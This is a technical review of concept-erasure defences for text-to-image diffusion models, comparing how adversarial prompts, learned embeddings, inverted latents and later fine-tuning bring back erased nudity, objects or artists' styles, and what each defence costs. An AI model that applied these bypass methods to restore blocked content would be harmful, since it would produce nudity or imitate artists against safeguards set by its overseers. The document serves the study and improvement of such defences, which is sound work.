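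### Adversarial prompts

The next table gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the three papers that include text-side methods. Han and Li report the share of safe images, which the table converts to attack success rates. Bandara and colleagues used three lists of Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the table shows the average result. Safe Latent Diffusion was run at its Max setting in Han and Li's tests and at its Strong setting in the other two papers.

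| Attack prompts | Source | Unprotected | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | ESD | UCE | RECE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Han and Li | 100% | 33% | 50% | 36% | – | 5% | 27% |
| Ring-A-Bell | *TEA* | 98% | 97% | 77% | 26% | 22% | – | – |
| Ring-A-Bell | Bandara and colleagues | 93% | 12% | 55% | 77% | 21% | 9% | 93% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Han and Li | 100% | 70% | 28% | 4% | – | 27% | 0% |
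| MMA-Diffusion | *TEA* | 93% | 87% | 41% | 46% | 76% | – | – |
| MMA-Diffusion | Bandara and colleagues | 68% | 8% | 30% | 25% | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| P4D | Han and Li | 63% | 20% | 27% | 17% | – | 14% | 2% |
| P4D | *TEA* | 86% | 63% | 49% | 26% | 33% | – | – |
| P4D | Bandara and colleagues | 70% | 12% | 39% | 50% | 38% | 21% | 68% |

Three orderings hold wherever the papers allow a check:

- RECE let through fewer attacks than SAFREE in all six comparisons, although the gap on MMA-Diffusion was small.
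- UCE was much better than SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, and SAFREE was better than UCE on MMA-Diffusion.
- Every paper includes at least one weight edit from another team that beat SAFREE on all three sets. In *TEA*, four such edits let through an average of 1% to 4% of attacks, compared with 56% for SAFREE. Two of them, AdvUnlearn and DES, retrain the text encoder.

The ranking of SAFREE and ESD varies between papers. ESD beat SAFREE on all three sets in Han and Li's tests and on two in *TEA*, but only on MMA-Diffusion in Bandara and colleagues' tests. The ranking of SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion also varies.

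Existing weight edits also had a much smaller advantage on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. An average of 25% of attacks succeeded against SAFREE and DES alike, compared with 43% without protection. *TEA*'s own method let through 7%.

SAFREE may fail partly because its filter stops too early. The filter lasts only five to seven steps, usually out of 50 or more. Bandara and colleagues restricted Spectral Nullification to about the first five of 30 steps and kept 62% of its full effect on P4D, while using it only in the last ten steps had almost no effect. However, 90% of a concept's measured influence did not appear until about step 14 for content such as nudity, and about step 22 for styles. Stopping early is probably a minor cause of SAFREE's failures, because the step rule made little difference in its own ablation.

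### Learned embeddings and starting images

A concept can also enter the model without a written prompt. Weng and colleagues used embeddings learned from pictures of the target, and starting latents inverted from such pictures. They derived both kinds of input from either the original model or the edited one. The table shows how often the object appeared, averaged over ten classes such as birds and trucks. Receler is a weight edit that trains small eraser modules.

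| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| Adversarial prompt | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Learned embedding, original model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Learned embedding, edited model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, original model | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, edited model | 93% | 95% | 94% |

Receler resisted the adversarial prompts, but a suitable starting latent brought the object back about as often as it did with the other two methods. UCE's 95% is unsurprising because an empty prompt contains none of the text vectors UCE targets.

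Most text-side methods should have the same weakness, because SAFREE, CGCE and a prompt rewriter would find nothing to change in an empty prompt. A negative prompt would still steer the image away from the target at every step, but none of these papers tests whether that is enough.

The issue also affects ordinary products that let users upload a picture to edit. Han and Li gave edited models 800 nude images with a prompt asking for a naked person. Nudity still appeared in 88% of the outputs for ESD, 71% for RECE and 92% for MACE, compared with 4% for their own method. They left out SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion because the available code was not compatible with the image-editing software.

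### Damage to unrelated images

The table compares images generated from ordinary COCO captions. Han and Li's FID presumably measures the distance from real photographs, since the unprotected model also has a score. *TEA* gives no FID for the unprotected model, so its figures probably measure the distance from that model's images.

| Method | CLIP score, Han and Li | FID, Han and Li | CLIP score, *TEA* | FID, *TEA* |
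|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 31.3 | 19.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 28.6 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 13.5 |
| SAFREE | 30.7 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| ESD | 29.9 | 23.6 | 30.6 | 12.0 |
| UCE | – | – | 31.3 | 11.8 |
| RECE | 30.5 | 22.1 | – | – |
| MACE | 28.9 | 24.0 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | – | – | 29.2 | 14.4 |
| DES | – | – | 30.5 | 14.1 |

SAFREE's images matched their captions better than ESD's in both papers. Its FID was slightly better than ESD's in *TEA* but clearly worse in Han and Li's tests. Safe Latent Diffusion did more damage than SAFREE by every measure. AdvUnlearn, one of the most robust weight edits, had a lower CLIP score than either text-side method in *TEA*, so its resistance to attack comes with a poorer match between image and caption.

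As in its developers' own tests, SAFREE was not very selective with artists' styles. When the target was Van Gogh, it changed images in other styles by an LPIPS distance of 0.25 in *TEA* and 0.31 in Han and Li's tests. The distances were 0.05 for UCE, 0.09 for RECE and 0.26 for ESD. UCE and RECE also changed the Van Gogh images less, which may mean they removed less of his style. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAFREE changed the other artists' images more than Van Gogh's (0.49 compared with 0.41).

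Weight edits do the most damage to concepts that resemble the target. After ESD erased an object, Wei and colleagues' classifier recognised 88% of random other objects but only 75% of similar ones, such as motorcycles when bicycles were erased. The damage was greater for styles, with recognition of similar artists falling from 69% to 20% with ESD and to 30% with UCE, but only to 58% with MACE. A text-side method that leaves unflagged prompts alone could avoid this damage if its detector can tell similar concepts apart.

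### Why one method's scores differ between papers

The largest disagreement is over Safe Latent Diffusion at its Strong setting, which let through 87% of MMA-Diffusion attacks in *TEA* and 8% in Bandara and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that the two papers used different lists of unwanted content. The original, general list includes neither churches nor Picasso, so Bandara and colleagues must have changed it for their 36 concepts. If they also used a nudity-specific list for the attacks, while *TEA* kept the general one, the two papers tested very different defences under the same name.

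The detector's threshold also affects the measured success rate, since a lower threshold makes the detector report nudity more often. *TEA* lowered NudeNet's threshold to 0.45 for MMA-Diffusion and counted 93% of the unprotected model's images as successful attacks. Bandara and colleagues kept 0.6 and counted 68%. But Han and Li also used 0.6 and counted 100%, so other choices must affect the rate too, perhaps which body parts count as nudity.

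Changing the judge can affect the results even more. *TEA* tested the same FLUX images with NudeNet and with LlavaGuard. On MMA-Diffusion, the unprotected model scored 68% with NudeNet and 12% with LlavaGuard. NudeNet often flagged the shoulders or midriffs of clothed people.

Some papers also define success differently. Sun and colleagues divide the number of nude images after erasure by the number before. If a defence lowers nudity from 60% of images to 30%, they report an attack success rate of 50%, where most papers would report 30%. Their figures for ESD and UCE, including 62% and 94% on P4D, therefore can't be compared directly with the others.

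The share of attacks that succeed against a method depends partly on the base model. With SAFREE, 49% of P4D attacks succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26% on version 3.5. Without it, the models produced nudity in 86% and 47% of cases, so SAFREE blocked slightly under half of the successful attacks on both. An undisclosed negative prompt can also change the success rate, as Nguyen and Patel found when they ran SAFREE with and without one.

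Some baseline results may be faulty. MACE performed almost exactly like the unprotected model in Bandara and colleagues' tests, although it was among the strongest methods in several other papers. The most plausible explanation is that they ran a version that had not erased nudity. In Han and Li's style results, ESD's scores for Kelly McKernan are identical to those *TEA* reports for UCE, which suggests a copying error.

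Even running time depends on the software. Wei and colleagues report that weight edits make generation at least twice as slow, while *TEA* lists no slowdown for ESD or UCE and about 50% for SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion. The supplement to *EMMA* resolves the contradiction by tracing the delay to how each team's code runs the edited models. These models need the same amount of arithmetic as the originals, except for Concept Ablation, which used more steps.

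The supplement also shows that classifiers are less reliable on images from edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled the objects in 50 images per concept and method by hand, for four erased objects and three weight edits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the hand labels, their chosen classifier scored 0.97 on images from the unedited model and 0.68 on images from edited ones. The two alternatives they tried did worse, at 0.51 and 0.37. A difference of a few percentage points between two weight edits may therefore come from classifier error.

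## Whether suppression lasts after release, fine-tuning or combination

The scores so far were measured with the defence switched on and the weights as the researchers left them. After release, the defence may be switched off, the weights may be changed, or both, and what can go wrong depends on who runs the model.

### Who can switch a method off

The main argument for weight edits, which Gandikota and colleagues made for ESD, is that a user can't simply switch them off. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument against SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion.

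The argument doesn't apply to a hosted service, which is the setting that research on weight edits often assumes. For example, *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) mainly considers an attacker who controls only the prompt. Against that attacker, it makes no difference whether the safeguard is in the weights or in the code around them.

Even for a downloaded model, the argument holds only if the unedited version is unavailable. Most of the edits in this literature start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a user who wants Van Gogh's style back can download the original. An edit confined to the text encoder, such as AdvUnlearn, is also easy to remove, because a user can load the public CLIP encoder instead.

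### What later fine-tuning brings back

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on a few photographs of a pet, a person or a product. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether this ordinary fine-tuning brings back erased concepts. They erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used DreamBooth, a common personalisation technique, to teach each edited model to draw a particular dog from four photographs in 200 training steps. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after fine-tuning. The table's adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk.

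| Weight edit | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Guns, ordinary prompts | Guns, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 76% → 91% | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 86% → 89% | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% → 83% | 94% → 95% | 26% → 30% | 64% → 70% |
| SPM | 44% → 58% | 92% → 94% | 22% → 24% | 60% → 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
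| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, was among the best methods before fine-tuning but lost most of its resistance to attack afterwards. ResAlign, which simulates later fine-tuning while it erases, had similar results on nudity before and after. Van Gogh's style returned less. After fine-tuning, it appeared in 8% of ESD's images, up from 2%, and stayed at 2% for UCE. A few results improved. For example, ESD let through 47% of P4D attacks for guns before fine-tuning and 24% after, so small changes in either direction mean little.

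Li, Xiong and colleagues propose their own remedy, SHACE. They first fine-tune the original model on unrelated subjects and find the attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, whose output hardly changes. They then freeze the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that the edit changes other heads instead. They expect later training to preserve the stable heads' original behaviour, and so to pull those heads back towards it if erasure had changed them.

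Freezing some heads clearly helps. With none frozen, the share of images showing guns on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34%. But the choice of heads matters less to lasting suppression than the explanation implies. After fine-tuning, the success rate of adversarial prompts rose by 6 percentage points with the stable heads frozen, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable ones. Freezing the stable heads mainly lowered the success rate before fine-tuning, which was 10%, compared with 34% for random heads and 28% for the least stable ones.

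Much more of an erased concept can return when the new training images resemble it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. Recognition of the erased people rose from 14% to 95% for ESD and from 4% to 39% for MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% for UCE. In a similar test with cars, ships and birds, recognition rose from 19% to 99% for ESD and stayed below 5% for MACE and UCE.

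UCE's durability seems to depend on the concept. UCE replaces a name with a general term, which suits concepts that a few words can identify. Nudity has no such name, and it nearly doubled in UCE's images after the training on dog images.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear diffusion model. Let $P_C$ project onto the directions that the edit cleared and $P_S$ onto the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the cleared directions then has a size of at least

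$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$. They conclude that any overlap between the two sets of directions makes some return inevitable. The bound proves less than that. If even one fine-tuning direction is perpendicular to the cleared ones, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

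*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes the same pattern in networks trained on logical clauses, where training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one. It proposes two explanations. Almost any change to the weights may make the hidden clause usable again, or the clauses may share parts of the network, so that improving one rebuilds another.

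A small amount of training on an erased concept can restore it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test on six models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased. Small trainable matrices were added to the U-Net and trained for 100 steps, with one Van Gogh image per step. A classifier then found the style in at least 81% of images from ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune, and in all images from the paper's own method, CeFlune. The figure for AdvUnlearn was much lower, at 27.5%, probably because the new training changed the U-Net while AdvUnlearn's edit is in the text encoder. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight edits can guarantee resistance to such deliberate relearning.

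Distillation is another kind of later training that can weaken an edit. Ziv and Sharif found that an edit worked less well in a few-step student model than in its teacher, whether they edited the teacher before distilling it or edited the student directly. One cause they identify is that distillation builds guidance into the student's weights, which distorts the direction that a method like ESD trains against. Their edit for few-step models, DICE, left 4.6% of FLUX-schnell's images unsafe, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tested.

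A text-side method can't fade in this way, because the software applies it to every request. It could still miss a concept that fine-tuning has attached to a made-up word.

### Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

One reason edits are so easily undone may be that they never removed the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the model retains the concept, but prompting for it no longer steers generation towards it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept from any input.

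They erased ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then tried to bring them back in several ways:

- Textual inversion searches for an embedding that still produces the concept.
- In the completion test, the original model generates the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps from a prompt for the concept, and the edited model finishes the image.
- The noise test adds extra random noise at every step, which lets generation wander from its usual path, and keeps the image most similar to the concept.

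The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

| Method | Named in prompt | Textual inversion | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
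|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 43% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 37% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 3% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods look nearly perfect when the prompt names the concept. The other tests show that UCE, both versions of ESD and RECE mostly avoid the concept, while the remaining three remove much more of it and do more damage to unrelated concepts.

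This split has exceptions. STEREO resisted textual inversion, but the concept returned in 21% of images when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps. A model edited with the task-vector method could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night*. Both tests give the edited model a partial image that already shows the concept, so success is weaker evidence that the model retains the concept than generating it from noise would be.

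The results make the two families look more alike. ESD and UCE do roughly what a text-side method does, but they store the change in the model file. Although this makes the change harder to remove, the model can still draw the concept for a user who finds another way to ask for it.

### Adding guidance to an edited model

Adding a text-side method to an edited model may not improve suppression, and guidance can weaken it. When Wu and colleagues added POSI's rewriting to ESD, it made no difference on I2P. Shin and colleagues added Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE to models edited with DUO, which fine-tunes on pairs of unsafe and safe images. DUO's setting $\beta$ keeps the edited model close to the original, so a lower $\beta$ means a stronger edit. The table gives the attack success rate for nudity on 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. "Learned" marks a fix that replaces the written list of unsafe phrases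 with an embedding learned from images.

| $\beta$ | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With Safe Latent Diffusion, learned | With SAFREE | With SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| 500 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 28% | 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 56% | 52% | 6% | 43% | 5% |

With written phrases, Safe Latent Diffusion barely helped at three of the four settings, and SAFREE made the defence worse at two.

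The proposed cause is that an edited model no longer responds to the phrases. The guidance formula shows how this could happen. A negative prompt adds the term

$$-(s-1)(e_{\text{neg}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

If the edit makes the model treat "nudity" like an empty prompt, as UCE does, the difference in brackets is zero and the negative prompt has no effect. ESD could be worse, because its training target for the concept's name is $e_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(e_c - e_{\text{empty}})$, with $e_c$ from the original model. Using that name as the negative prompt then gives

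$$+(s-1)\,\eta\,(e_c - e_{\text{empty}})$$

which pushes the image *towards* the concept. Real training only approximates this target, and Shin and colleagues tested only DUO, so the reversal remains a prediction.

The explanation fits Safe Latent Diffusion better than SAFREE, which never uses the image network to make a prediction from its phrases. SAFREE may instead do poorly because the attacks that still work on an edited model use directions its phrases don't cover.

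The repair relies on edited models still being able to generate the concept. For nudity, Shin and colleagues generated 77 explicit images with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used textual inversion to find one embedding that made the edited model reproduce them. They then used that embedding in place of the phrases in Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, the attack success rate fell from 28% to 1% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 32% to 4% with SAFREE. Learning the embedding took about 15 minutes per edited model on an RTX 3090. An embedding learned at $\beta = 500$ also worked on the other three models, where at most 9% of attacks succeeded.

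The images changed more as a result. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, their similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with Safe Latent Diffusion, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of that change is intended, because every test prompt was unsafe. The tests included no harmless prompts, so any adverse effect on ordinary users' images is unknown.

The incompatibility is also less general than the paper's title suggests. On 150 prompts for violent or otherwise inappropriate images, Safe Latent Diffusion with written phrases lowered the share of unsafe images from 81% to 42% for the mildest edit. It raised the share only for the strongest edit, from 39% to 44%.

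Two methods that act during generation may be easier to combine. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a second safety method to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3. The addition lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 28% to 4% and the CLIP score from 31.2 to 30.8. In a separate timing test on an H100 graphics card, the second method added 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE's 4.94.

### What each approach costs to run

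A weight edit takes time once, while most text-side methods add a little time to every image. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), which introduced AdaVD, timed both approaches removing ten concepts on one A40 graphics card.

| Method | Set-up for ten concepts | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 10,410 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| SPM | 72,850 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
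| MACE | 535 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | none | 1.4 seconds |
| AdaVD | 4 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

MACE generates each image half a second faster than Safe Latent Diffusion, so it recovers its set-up time after 1,070 images. Concept Ablation needs about 20,800 images to do so. SPM never recovers its set-up time, because its add-on modules make it slower per image than Safe Latent Diffusion. UCE's edit takes less than a minute, and in one comparison UCE was three seconds per image faster than SAFREE, which would make up for the editing time within about 20 images.

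Running time is therefore a poor reason for a busy service to choose most text-side methods. The exceptions are a plain negative prompt, which adds no time where guidance already requires a second prediction, and CGCE and PromptGuard, which add only hundredths of a second.

The text-side methods have a clearer advantage when the list of concepts changes. Adding a phrase to a negative prompt takes effect on the next image. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports that CARE, a refinement of AdaVD that protects related concepts better, takes 1.2 seconds to prepare. With a weight edit, changing the list requires another round of editing and testing. Tu and colleagues point out that many edits also store separate parameters for each concept, and that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing people in general as they erased more celebrities. They reduce both problems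 by erasing related concepts as a group. Long lists can also weaken a negative prompt.

Anyone who still has the original weights can undo a mistaken edit by reloading them, but someone who has only the edited file must retrain. For this reason, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* suggests that the quick return of Van Gogh's style could be useful if the requirement to erase a concept changes.

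### A hosted service and a downloadable model

Suppose a hosted service makes 100,000 images a day on hardware like that in the AdaVD test and has to block ten cartoon characters permanently. Safe Latent Diffusion would use about 14 extra hours of graphics-card time every day, while MACE would need nine minutes once, so editing the model is the better choice for this fixed list.

If the owner of another character complains, the service can add the character's name to a negative prompt at once and edit the weights later. If the name spoils harmless pictures, an engineer can delete it from the prompt. The service should test the edit and the negative prompt together. For characters it has already erased, it may need a learned embedding, which it can keep secret.

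The service might also let customers fine-tune the model on their own photographs, which could unintentionally weaken the edit even though the provider still controls the software. A text-side method is then useful as a second safeguard, provided that it still detects the concept in the customer's new vocabulary.

A developer who publishes a model's weights and doesn't want it to imitate a living artist could include a negative prompt in the accompanying code, but users could remove it. A UCE edit would stop the artist's name from producing the style for most users, and it would probably survive fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, such as a user's dog. But a user with a collection of the artist's pictures could still restore the style by retraining the model in minutes, or by learning an embedding without changing the weights.

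The developer couldn't safely add the learned-embedding repair either, because publishing the embedding would give users a vector that makes the edited model draw the erased concept. If the edit damaged another artist's style, the developer could publish a corrected file but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.
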